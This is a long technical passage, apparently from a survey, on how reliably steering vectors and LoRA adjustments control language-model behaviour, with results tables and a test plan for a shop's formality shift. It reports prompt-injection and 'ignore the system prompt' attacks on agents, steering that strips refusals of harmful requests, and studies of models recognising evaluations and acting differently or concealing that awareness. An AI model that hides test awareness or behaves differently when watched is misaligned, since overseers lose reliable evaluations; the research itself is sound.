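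An adjustment that rarely fails on a single step can still fail often over a long agent task. If it works on 98% of steps, and failures are independent, the chance that it works on all 40 steps of a task is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. Failures are unlikely to be fully independent, since one bad step can lead to another and the same kind of step may fail every time. The household-task scores for LatentSkill reflect such failures only when they prevent the agent from finishing the task. An agent steered to be polite could send a customer one rude message and still finish its task. To detect that, a developer has to score every step.

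## Contrary instructions and several adjustments at once

An adjustment is often combined with other influences on the model's behavior. A customer may ask the shop's model to write less formally, a developer may train the model further on other data, or the shop may add a second adjustment for short answers. Each of these changes the same hidden states as the first adjustment, so testing that adjustment alone may not reliably predict how the model will behave in use.

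### When a user asks for the opposite

Wu, Yu and colleagues tested contrary requests through *suppression*, keeping a concept out of the answers. They applied the shifts they had trained with RePS, their preference objective, at negative strength. They compared this with using a *system prompt*, a developer's instruction included in every conversation, to tell the model to avoid the concept. They used AxBench's scoring but replaced the concept score c with 2 − c, so an answer with no trace of the concept gets full marks.

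In the first test, the questions invited the concept but included no instruction to disregard anything. Prompting did better than the vector on every model. On the 27B model, prompting scored 1.258 and the vector scored 1.031.

The second test used 20 rules that a program can check, and users explicitly told the model not to follow its system prompt. The researchers trained new vectors for these rules and tried placing the system prompt before or after the user's message.

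| Model | Prompt before | Prompt after | RePS vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.561 | 0.320 | 0.952 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 0.561 | 0.320 | 0.518 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.427 | 0.171 | 0.870 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.275 | 0.135 | 0.734 |

On the two largest models, the vector withstood contrary instructions far better than prompting did. Prompting got worse as the models grew, and Wu, Yu and colleagues suggest that a model that follows instructions well also follows an instruction to ignore the earlier ones. They conclude that the vector is more robust on all the models, but this depends on the layer. At layer 31 of the 9B model, it did slightly worse than a prompt placed first.

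The fall from 1.258 to 0.275 cannot be attributed to pressure alone. The first figure comes from 100 concepts scored by a model judge and the second from 20 rules checked by a program, and the rules may be harder to suppress. Comparing methods within each test is more reliable.

A third test, on the 12B model, filled a long context with examples of answers that broke the rule. The vector did much better than a system prompt at the start of the context, but only about as well as one placed after the user's text. A developer facing only this kind of pressure could therefore move the system prompt instead of training a vector. But the model was then prone to revealing the prompt's wording, and this placement had done worst when users told the model to ignore its instructions, while the vector did well under both kinds of pressure.

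A generated LoRA also withstood contrary text better than a written instruction did. *LatentSkill* tests this by adding text to the prompt that is designed to take over the agent. On household tasks, the success rate with the *LatentSkill* LoRA fell from 74.3% to 38.6%, while the rate with the skill in the prompt fell from 52.9% to 8.6%. The agent kept about half of its success rate with the LoRA and about a sixth with the written skill. Even with the LoRA, though, it did worse under attack than the frozen model did with no skill and no attack (43.6%).

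Extracted vectors can override a prompt too. In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026), the prompt specified one programming language or library while the vector steered towards another. The model often followed the vector when it steered towards something common, such as Python or NumPy. The effect was weaker for rarer libraries, and one model was much easier to steer in some directions than in others.

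### How an adjustment could resist words

A written rule and a written objection both influence the answer through attention, and either can outweigh the other. The program adds a learned shift from outside the text, at every token, regardless of what the conversation contains.

The user's words still affect the hidden state to which the program adds the shift. Suppose the shop's shift raises formality by 2 and a customer's request lowers it by 3. The net change is −1, so the answer comes out casual. An adjustment that sets formality to a fixed value, as LoReFT can, would remove the request's effect in that direction. But the request may also have changed the hidden state in other directions, and later layers can still use those changes. Whether the adjustment overrides the request therefore depends on the sizes and directions of their effects, so it may override one request but not another.

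The second RePS test also somewhat favoured the vector, because an order to ignore the system prompt matters less when there is no system prompt. Both kinds of pressure came from known ways of defeating prompts, so the results don't show what would happen if somebody searched for wording that defeats the vector.

A constant shift is also the same no matter who is asking. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) gives examples in which the system prompt and the user's message conflict over how often the word "like" should appear. The steering vector pushed the model towards more uses, regardless of which instruction called for them. In one case the system prompt allowed fewer than two uses, but at strength 8 the model wrote "like" well over 300 times in a nonsensical answer. So one strong adjustment can't make the model follow customers' requests about tone but refuse their requests for other people's addresses,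 unless the frozen model responds to it differently in the two cases.

### After further training

Developers often fine-tune a model again after somebody else has steered it. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested whether the steering survives. They extracted one direction for refusing harmful requests and one for brevity, then wrote the steering into the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For brevity, they changed the matrices that write to the residual stream:

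W → W + a·ddᵀW

Here d is the unit-length direction, and a sets how much to amplify the component of W's output along d. For refusal, they removed or weakened that component instead.

They then trained all the weights in one of two ordinary ways, either supervised training on example answers or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a separate reward model scores the model's own answers. The table gives averages over the five models.

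| | Original | Steered | After supervised training | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of brief answers, in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

The share of the steering left is the remaining effect divided by the original effect. In the smallest model, steering cut the refusal rate from 0.97 to 0.08, and supervised training raised it back to 0.63, which left (0.97 − 0.63)/(0.97 − 0.08), or 38%, of the effect. On average, supervised training left 31% of the effect on refusal and 73% of the effect on brevity, while RLHF left 98% and 103%. The two kinds of training used different data, so these results don't show that RLHF preserves more of the steering in general.

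Glass and colleagues think that the effect faded where the training examples opposed it. They estimate that only about one supervised example in a thousand was a refusal, so a few opposing examples may be enough to weaken the effect. The data had no comparable examples favoring long answers. However, the averages for brevity combine very different results. The three Llama models kept all of the effect, while Qwen3-14B kept 29% and SOLAR-10.7B kept none. These two models also kept the least of the effect on refusal, so how much of an effect remains seems to depend on the model as well as the data.

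Training reversed at most 0.79% of the steering's change to the weights in any run, even where the old behaviour returned. The models must have recovered that behaviour in some other way, which the experiment didn't identify. A developer who checks that the steering is still present in the weights therefore learns little about whether it still works.

These results come from merging extracted directions into the weights and then fully fine-tuning the model. Glass and colleagues expect the merged change to survive later LoRA training too, but didn't test it. Later training can't overwrite an adjustment kept outside the weights unless it also trains that adjustment. The adjustment can still work poorly once the model changes. For example, vectors trained on the mathematics version of Qwen2.5-7B lowered accuracy in the instruction-tuned version.

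### Adding two vectors

*Composition* means applying several adjustments at once so that each has its intended effect. *Interference* is any change one adjustment makes to another's effect.

Suppose the shop adds a vector for formality, v₁ = (1, 0), and one for brevity, v₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.6. Their sum is (1.6, 0.8). Measured along v₁, the total push is 1.6 instead of 1, and measured along v₂ it is

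1.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.6

So each behaviour gets 60% more push than the shop intended. If v₂ were (−0.6, 0.8), the sum would be (0.4, 0.8) and each behaviour would get only 40% of the intended push. For two vectors of length 1, the push along each is 1 plus their cosine, so it matches the intended amount only when the vectors are at right angles.

Real vectors can overlap this much. At one layer, *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for concise and expert answers, and 0.46 between those for casual and empathetic ones. If all four had length 1, adding the two vectors in each pair would give a push along each vector's direction of 0.55 for the first pair and 1.46 for the second. Gröger and colleagues' learned shifts kept at least half of their gain only between 0.61 and 1.86 times the trained size. Since 0.55 is below that range, the concise and expert vectors could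 lose most of their effect when combined.

A developer could compensate by raising both strengths to 1/0.55, or about 1.8. The combined vector would then be 1.9 times as long as either original, and longer vectors are more likely to damage the text.

### Tests of two or more behaviours

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) combined extracted vectors for writing styles, such as a formal tone or rhetorical questions. Combining two vectors lowered each style's score by an average of 20 to 40 points out of 100 on Qwen2.5-7B and 16 to 26 on Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the method. With four, most methods produced little or none of the requested styles in summaries and emails.

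Putting the vectors at right angles still left drops of 28.5 points on Qwen and 15.7 on Llama, and many answers became incoherent. This was a limited test of right angles, because the correction applied only when both vectors worked best at the same layer. The vectors' strength probably explains part of the damage. The researchers had set each vector to the strength that gave the most style while the text stayed coherent, so using two together could easily make the text incoherent. Averaging vectors of equal length kept the text much more coherent but weakened the styles in most cases.

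Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, made models answer briefly and in another language by adding two extracted vectors, one for brevity and one for the language, at the layer where each worked best. On all four models, this combination generally did worse than prompting for both, and the results varied a good deal between languages. Kang and colleagues conjecture that vectors combine better the closer they are to perpendicular. But the language and brevity vectors were already nearly perpendicular, so their small overlap may not be the main problem.

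The largest of these tests is in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*. It covers 15 rules about language, length, capital letters and number of sentences, with 1,000 prompts for each combination of rules. The paper's method trains one input vector per rule, as in prompt tuning, and another that stands for "and". Training adjusts the vectors so that the model imitates the answers it gives when the instructions are written out. The table shows the percentage of Qwen3-8B's answers that followed every rule. "Held-out" combinations include at least one rule that the researchers left out when training the "and" vector.

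| Method | Two rules | Three rules | Two, held-out | Three, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 83.7 | 71.8 | 54.0 |
| Merged LoRAs | 81.5 | 58.4 | 44.8 | 17.6 |
| Extracted vectors | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Input vectors, no "and" | 81.3 | 59.6 | 62.1 | 33.2 |
| Input vectors with "and" | 90.9 | 83.1 | 76.9 | 59.5 |
| The same, plus instructions | 92.2 | 87.9 | 76.3 | 62.9 |

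Merged LoRAs scored 9 points below written instructions with two rules and 25 points below with three. Each LoRA had been trained on one rule alone. The input vectors had the same weakness until the researchers trained the "and" vector, which suggests that a model can learn to combine adjustments as a separate skill. The failure of the extracted vectors isn't good evidence of interference, because such vectors are also poor at enforcing exact rules one at a time.

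All of these rules concern the form of an answer, which a program can check. A pair such as "be formal" and "admit uncertainty" would be harder to score and might interfere with each other differently.

### Adding LoRA updates

At a single matrix, two LoRA updates combine exactly. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025), a study of image generators, states the identity:

(w₁ΔW₁ + w₂ΔW₂)h = w₁ΔW₁h + w₂ΔW₂h

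It also reports that whether the updates were orthogonal made little difference to merging. The identity holds only for a given h. Once the first matrix has changed the hidden state, every later matrix receives an input that neither LoRA was trained on.

Merging can damage some abilities more than others. In *Audit Before You Merge* (2026), merging four LoRAs into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one after another lowered accuracy on school-level mathematics from 70.7% to 60.3% and on programming from 62.8% to 44.5%, but barely changed accuracy on a more difficult mathematics test. When one of the four LoRAs was defective, the drop in accuracy on school-level mathematics roughly doubled. Merging can also bring back unwanted behaviour. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that models with merged adapters leaked reasoning traces into their answers.

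LoRAs from a hypernetwork have an additional problem because they resemble each other. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared LoRAs that each store one passage of text. The average cosine between two LoRAs was 0.888 when SHINE generated them, and at most 0.025 when they came from ordinary training on the same passages. Adding such similar LoRAs mostly amplifies what they have in common. The sum of five updates of equal length is 4.8 times as long as one of them if each pair has a cosine of 0.888, compared with 2.2 times if they are at right angles.

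Latent Merger combines the passages earlier, inside the hypernetwork. SHINE first turns a passage into an intermediate list of numbers, and its last part turns that list into a LoRA. Latent Merger averages the lists for all the passages, adds a learned correction, and passes the result through the last part once, which produces a single LoRA of normal size. The table shows how much the answers overlapped with the correct ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. The score was 56.8 when each question was answered using a separate LoRA made from its own passage.

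| Method | 2 passages | 5 passages | 10 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the LoRAs | 12.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Averaging the LoRAs | 44.3 | 29.2 | 24.7 |
| Latent Merger | 50.2 | 39.8 | 30.2 |

Averaging avoids the excessive strength, but with five passages it also reduces what is specific to each passage to a fifth of its strength. Latent Merger keeps more, but with ten passages it still lost nearly half of the reference score. Yang and colleagues tested only question answering and say that conflicting sources remain untested. Their results concern stored facts, so they give little indication of whether the method could combine formality with brevity.

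*LatentSkill* handles the shared part more directly. If two skills consist of a shared part s and their own parts a and b, adding their LoRAs gives roughly 2s + a + b. The researchers instead generated a LoRA for each section of the written skills and included the shared sections only once, to get s + a + b. They combined a skill for examining objects under a lamp with one for picking up and placing objects, then tested the agent on 31 lamp tasks.

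| Adjustment | Tasks completed, out of 31 |
|---|---|
| Lamp skill only | 21 |
| Both LoRAs added | 20 |
| One LoRA from both texts | 19 |
| Shared sections included once | 25 |

The best result is only four tasks better than the lamp skill alone. The test also had no pick-and-place tasks, so although adding the second skill this way didn't harm the first, we can't tell whether the agent could use both.

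### Choosing an adjustment for each token

Another way to avoid interference is to keep the adjustments separate. Ekin and colleagues placed seven sets of LARA modules on one frozen model: two for code, and one each for general instructions, mathematics, medicine, summaries and preferred answers. A small *router* uses each token's hidden state to assign the seven sets weights that add up to 1, and the program adds the weighted average of their corrections. Together, the seven sets take up 33 megabytes, whereas seven copies of the model would need 21.6 gigabytes.

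For the six fine-tuned behaviours, the measure of success is the perplexity with the right module alone divided by the perplexity with the router. For the first code module, this is 1.77/1.98, or 0.89. The six scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.99, and the preference module kept all its accuracy. The measure is generous because its lowest realistic value is well above zero. If the frozen model had a perplexity of 8 on medical text, using no module would score 7.09/8, also 0.89.

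The router mostly selects one module instead of combining several. On mathematics and medical text, it gave the right module at least 94% of the weight. The second of the two code modules got only 56% of the weight on its own text, but the two are similar enough that mixing them did little harm.

Ekin and colleagues also looked for cases where a style and a subject acted on the same token. The preference module got an average weight of 0.13 alongside the main module on general instructions, and 0.03 on mathematics and medicine. They note that these are routing weights and that they didn't test whether the blended text was closer to what people prefer. There is reason to doubt that it was, since Gröger and colleagues' learned shifts kept only 3% of their effect on four traits when scaled to a quarter of their trained size. The shop wants formality on every token, whatever the subject. Because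 the router's weights must add up to 1, giving formality more weight leaves less for everything else, so a style would probably need a separate strength outside the router.

### Behaviours that contradict each other

Some pairs can't be combined well by any of these methods because the behaviours conflict. *One Skill Takes Over* (2026) put two clashing written skills in one prompt, studied cases where the model followed only one, and then steered the model towards the other. Steering could reverse the choice, but on each of three models at most 13% of the steered answers followed both skills. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering in a random direction got the model to follow both just as often, and on Qwen3-4B, stronger steering broke the text.

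## What evidence would show that control is dependable

Suppose the shop adds a learned shift and its average formality score rises from 52 to 81 out of 100. To conclude that it now controls formality, the shop must rely on several other premises, any of which could be false despite the higher score. The table gives a test that could refute each premise.

| Premise | A test that could refute it |
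|---|---|
| The adjustment caused the change | Try random and sign-reversed vectors of the same length |
| The score measures formality | Have people rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them |
| The effect follows the strength setting | Choose the strength on some questions and measure the effect on others |
| Other conduct stays within stated limits | Compare with a prompt that produces the same amount of formality |
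| The effect holds on new inputs and after retraining | Test other kinds of question, and retrain with new seeds |
| Failures are rare | Count failures question by question |
| Behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use | Compare test answers with a sample of live ones |

Reversing a vector takes minutes, but showing that failures are rare can require someone to read hundreds of answers. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* describes earlier benchmarks as covering the relevant questions only piecemeal.

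### Cause and strength

Comparing answers with and without the adjustment shows that adding something changed them, but not that the change came from what the examples taught. For example, in the test of clashing skills, a random direction did as well as the intended one on one model. A stricter control is to retrain the adjustment with shuffled labels, so that about half of its "formal" examples are really casual. If the shop trains 19 such controls and the labels make no difference, the real adjustment has only a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest gain.

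Testing a shift with its sign reversed takes less work. If a shift at strength 1 makes answers more formal, then at −1 it should make them less formal. If both raise the judge's formality score, the increase may come from something else that any disturbance causes, such as longer sentences. The test suits shifts better than adjustments like LoReFT, which can set a coordinate to a target value and have no obvious opposite.

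*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024), an early critique of how researchers tested steering, called for free-text tests, attention to the model's probabilities, measures that allow comparison between behaviours, and an informative baseline. Its own test used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 50 prompts, each with one continuation that showed the behaviour and one that didn't. An extracted vector for short-sighted choices made the far-sighted continuations less likely, by 0.05 on a normalised scale, but it also made the short-sighted ones less likely, by 0.03. A measure based only on the ratio would count this as a success.

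A developer who tries 14 steering strengths and reports the best score will usually report one that is too high. If all 14 were equally good and each average score had an independent standard error of 0.2, the best would look about 0.34 better than it was. AxBench avoids this by using separate instructions for choosing the strength and for scoring. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* used the same English prompts for both, and acknowledges that this may be somewhat optimistic.

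### Whether the judge is right

Language models used as judges produced many of the scores in this field, so their errors affect much of the evidence. For AxBench, five people each rated 30 steered answers. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with theirs, and the correlation between one person's ratings and another's was 0.57. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* cites this as support for using the same judge. But a correlation of 0.58 means that the judge's scores account for only about a third of the variation in people's scores. The low agreement between people also suggests that their ratings are imprecise.

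Formality may be especially hard to judge. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) steered a model to write like a human user, and 30 people rated 200 of its messages. The judge's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.80 for brevity but only 0.44 for informality, which was also the trait people agreed on least. But as the steering strength increased, the average combined rating on a five-point scale rose from 2.2 to 3.8 for people and from 1.6 to 3.4 for the judge. A judge can therefore track average ratings quite well and still be unreliable about whether a particular answer is too casual.

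Judges do better when the question has a clear answer. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) asked a judge only whether an answer was normal, related to the target concept or corrupted, and the judge was right 94% of the time. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, scored 1,200 texts without knowing which method had produced each one, and compared their scores with a judge's. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.78 for the presence of a concept, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for following the instruction.

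Much of the disagreement about instructions came from 176 cases in which the judge gave full marks to an answer that people thought only weakly related to the request. For example, when asked to "explain a belief", the model merely defined the word "belief". Errors like this don't average out over more answers, and they would raise the score of any adjustment that made the model's answers emptier.

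The choice of scorer can also change a result by more than the difference between two methods. In *Genesis Steering* (2026), a model judge classified 46.3% of answers to harmless requests as refusals, while a search for refusal phrases classified 34.4% of the same answers that way. A judge that agrees with people about one model's output may also agree less about another's. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), 15 people rated the quality of analogies in steered text, and the correlation between their ratings and the judge's ranged from 0.50 to 0.81 across three models. It was lowest on the model where steering had little effect, probably because similar answers are harder to rank.

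Adding a second automated judge does not replace human ratings. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), kappa was 0.51 between the judge and people but only 0.39 between judges. The 0.51 excludes one person whose ratings matched nobody else's, so the comparison makes human ratings look slightly better than they should.

### Questions unlike the ones used for tuning

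A test with fixed options can give the wrong idea of what a model will write when it answers freely. Pres and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B-Chat to accept changes to its own programming, then asked it to authorise a more formal tone. The model chose "yes" when given "yes" and "no" as options, but when asked the same question without options, it answered that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation.

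A single free-text answer can also mislead. In another example, the steered model's two most likely words at the decisive point, one far-sighted and one short-sighted, each had a probability of 0.39. The model chose the far-sighted option, which made the vector seem to have failed, but another draw could easily have given the opposite answer. A developer should therefore sample answers the same way the finished product will.

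Success with a general request doesn't guarantee success with a specific one either. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) test this in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* with SteerEval, a benchmark of 72 concepts at three levels of detail. The model might have to sound enthusiastic at the coarsest level, do so through celebratory emphasis at the middle level, and use the word "hooray" at the finest. They rewrote the test questions so that the wording wouldn't suggest the concept, and used separate questions to choose each vector's strength.

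The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over language, personality and sentiment. The score combines the concept, the instruction and fluency, and runs from 0 to 4.

| Method | Coarse | Middle | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Difference of means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Vector trained with RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

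Both vectors matched the prompt at the coarse level. At the fine level, the extracted vector scored barely higher than no steering, and the trained one lost more than a third of its score. On Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the trained vector scored only about 1.0 at the fine level. Xu and colleagues relate this to deeper levels of processing in the mind. A simpler explanation may be that adding a constant vector makes many related words more likely, while the task requires one particular word.

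Even if the shop shows that its shift makes answers formal, it can't assume that the shift will produce a required greeting. SteerEval covers only single questions and single behaviours, and describes its judge's scores as approximate.

### Side effects at equal efficacy

Suppose a prompt raises formality to 75 and the shift raises it to 81, but the shift also causes more factual errors. The extra errors might come from the shift itself or from the higher formality. To find out which, the shop can measure formality at several shift strengths, find the one that gives 75, and compare errors there. If no usable strength reaches 75, the shop has to use a milder prompt and compare errors at a lower level of formality.

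Pass marks should cover both requested and unrequested changes, because training can improve results on one while worsening them on the other. When Chang and colleagues rewarded a small Llama model only for changing the requested attribute by the right amount, unrequested change rose from 0.15 to 0.37. Rewarding it only for avoiding unrequested change lowered that figure to 0.03 but raised the error in the requested change from 0.99 to 1.46.

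Test requests should also include rare combinations of goals. People often ask for text that is "more formal and longer" but rarely "more formal but shorter", so a sample of ordinary requests would contain few of the second kind. Chang and colleagues therefore sampled goals evenly. With Llama-3.3-70B, the median error was 0.40 when a request moved formality and reading difficulty in the same direction, and 0.54 when it moved them in opposite directions. A business that wants short, formal answers should test that combination.

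### How many answers a failure rate needs

If each answer fails independently with probability p, the chance that n answers contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean answers, the highest failure rate we can't exclude at 95% confidence is

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Answers, none of which failed | Highest failure rate not excluded |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

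Five good answers in a demonstration are weak evidence of dependable control, because an adjustment that fails on 45% of questions would produce them about one time in 20. For larger samples with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate, p_max, is about 3/n, where n is the number of answers.

AxBench has 500 concepts, but each concept's score comes from only five test answers. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.8 among answers for one concept and 0.5 among the concepts' true averages. The overall average would then be accurate to about ±0.05, but one concept's average only to about ±0.7, on a scale from 0 to 2. The overall average is useful for comparing methods, but the shop can learn little from it about its one behaviour. Even LoRA, which had the best average in Gröger and colleagues' test on these concepts, scored 0 on 54 of them.

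Published error bars can also leave out important sources of variation. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* computes its intervals by resampling concepts, and states that these intervals don't include differences between training runs or additional errors by the judge.

The number of answers isn't always the number of independent trials. If the shop draws ten answers to each of 30 questions, it has 300 answers, but a question that causes one failure will probably cause several. The effective number is roughly

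n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 answers are worth about 55, so even a perfect result would exclude only failure rates above about 5%. One answer to each of 300 questions is much better evidence.

The bound also applies only to the mix of questions in the sample. Suppose 0.3% of customers write in Welsh and the model answers every one of them casually. A random sample of 299 questions has a 41% chance of containing no Welsh, and so of missing this failure. If a group matters, the shop has to sample it separately.

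Failures that the judge misses weaken the bound further. If the judge detects only 60% of true failures, finding none in 299 answers rules out failure rates above 1.7%, rather than above 1%. False alarms inflate the measured failure rate. A judge that wrongly fails 2% of good answers would report about six failures in 299 perfect ones.

The same arithmetic applies to retraining. If the shop trains its shift with five seeds and all five versions work, up to 45% of future training runs could still produce one that doesn't. The shop therefore has to repeat the test whenever it retrains.

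### Whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use

All of this assumes that a model behaves in real use as it did in the test. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in *EvalDetectBench* by showing 12 models transcripts of both and asking each model up to five questions about which kind it was reading. A model's result is the chance that it gives a test transcript a higher "test" score than a real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models' results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model did best in every family of closed models, so later models may well do better.

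Such figures depend on how researchers ask, since questions that worked well for one model could be nearly useless for another. Scores also varied with which model had written the real-use transcripts, a factor that accounted for 11% of the variation. The benchmark measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it changes its behaviour.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they know they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. But Hobbhahn reported in a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, that removing awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced it. These results may concern different kinds of awareness, since a model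 can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article by the AI policy institute IAPS, cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

Models' ability to recognize tests is already a serious problem for some purposes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. It also found that hidden states separated test prompts from real-use prompts in all six models it examined. Steering could therefore help with testing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal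 activations to make it behave in a test as it did with real users. A developer who tries this also has to check the activation adjustment for side effects.

Evaluation awareness should be less of a concern for the shop than for someone steering a model away from deception, because there is no obvious reason for a model to fake formality. But an adjustment may still interact with evaluation awareness, since telling models about the test changed some of their scores in FaithSteer-BENCH. The shop can reduce the risk by testing with real customer messages, including their typing errors and irrelevant details, instead of tidy questions written for the test.

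Results from other models are also a weak basis for predicting how well steering will work. Nearly all the steering experiments used open models, because researchers need access to the hidden states, and these models had at most a few tens of billions of parameters. Macocco and colleagues compared models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters before and after instruction tuning. Activation steering was far less effective after instruction tuning and tended to be weaker in larger models. All three methods they tested were based on recorded hidden states, so learned shifts may behave differently.

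The ranking of methods also depended on the task. Prompting and a small LoRA were better than activation steering at adding a concept but worse at removing toxic language. A developer can use such studies to decide which method to try first, but has to run the final test on the actual model and task.

### A test plan for the shop's formality shift

Before testing, the shop writes down its claim: with this shift at strength 1, fewer than 1% of answers to customers are too casual to send, and the share of correct answers falls by less than 2 percentage points. It commits to one shift, one version of the frozen model and one way of sampling answers. It then draws questions at random from the past three months, at most one per customer, and removes any it used for training or tuning.

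Two people read the answers in the last three tests without knowing which model wrote them. An answer fails if either reader would not send it.

| Test | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | 200 questions, with the real shift, 19 shifts trained on shuffled labels, and the real shift reversed | The real shift gives the largest gain, and the reversed one lowers formality |
| Strength | The same 200 questions at strengths 0.9 and 1.1 | At least 90% of the gain at strength 1 |
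| Correctness | 1,000 questions with known answers | A fall of 2 points or more excluded at 95% confidence |
| Failure rate | 473 questions, one answer each | At most one failure |
| Difficult groups | 59 complaints, 59 long conversations and 59 questions in Spanish | No failures |
| Live use | 59 answers from the first week | No failures |

A model judge can score the first two tests, because they only need averages. The shop should still check the judge's scores against people's scores on a few hundred answers. Each reader has 709 answers to read, which takes about six hours at 30 seconds per answer.

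The failure-rate test allows one failure because a test that allowed none would often reject a reliable shift. A shift that fails on only 0.1% of questions would pass a test of 299 answers with no failures 74% of the time, but would pass the test that allows one failure 92% of the time. A shift that fails on 1% has about a 5% chance of passing either test. The shop has to choose between the tests in advance, because if it started with 299 answers and extended the test after seeing a failure, a bad shift would have two chances to pass.

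Suppose the shift changes whether the answer is correct on 4% of questions. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference is √(0.04/1000), or about 0.6 points, so a measured fall of up to about 1 point would pass. With 100 questions, the standard error would be 2 points. A real fall of 3 points could then easily show up as "no significant difference", so the pass mark requires the shop to rule out a large fall.

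If the shift fails, the shop can improve it but needs new questions for the next test. The shop should also count its attempts, because more attempts make it more likely that a shift will pass by luck. If it tested ten different shifts that each failed on 1% of questions, the chance that at least one would pass the failure-rate test would be about 40%.

A passing result applies only to this shift on this model, with customers like those of the past three months. It doesn't show that the shop can set formality to a specific level, such as 60 or 70, which would also require calibrating the strength setting.

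### The objection that prompting fails too

Prompting would probably fail this plan too in many cases, and someone might object that the standard is therefore unreasonable. Chang and colleagues tried more detailed prompts, prompts that asked the model to explain its edits, and prompts that told it to change nothing else, but large side effects remained. Even the best of their Llama models moved text about as far in unrequested directions as in the requested one.

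But if both methods fail, the shop can't depend on either alone, though it may still use one. An occasional casual answer does little harm, so the shop could reasonably accept a 5% failure rate. If the adjustment is supposed to stop the model from giving out customers' addresses, even 0.1% may be too high, and the shop should add a separate check on the output.

Running the prompt through the same plan also makes the choice between the prompt and the shift fairer. If the two do equally well, the shop should use the prompt, which is cheaper. It should use the shift only if the shift does better on something the shop needs, such as keeping answers formal in long conversations.

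A developer can also sample several answers and keep the best. When Chang and colleagues did this with four answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the median error was 0.404, compared with 0.429 for a single answer from the much stronger GPT-4.1. They chose the best answer with the same formulas they used to score it. A developer can do this in deployment only when a program can measure the behaviour, and the model must generate four answers to every question.
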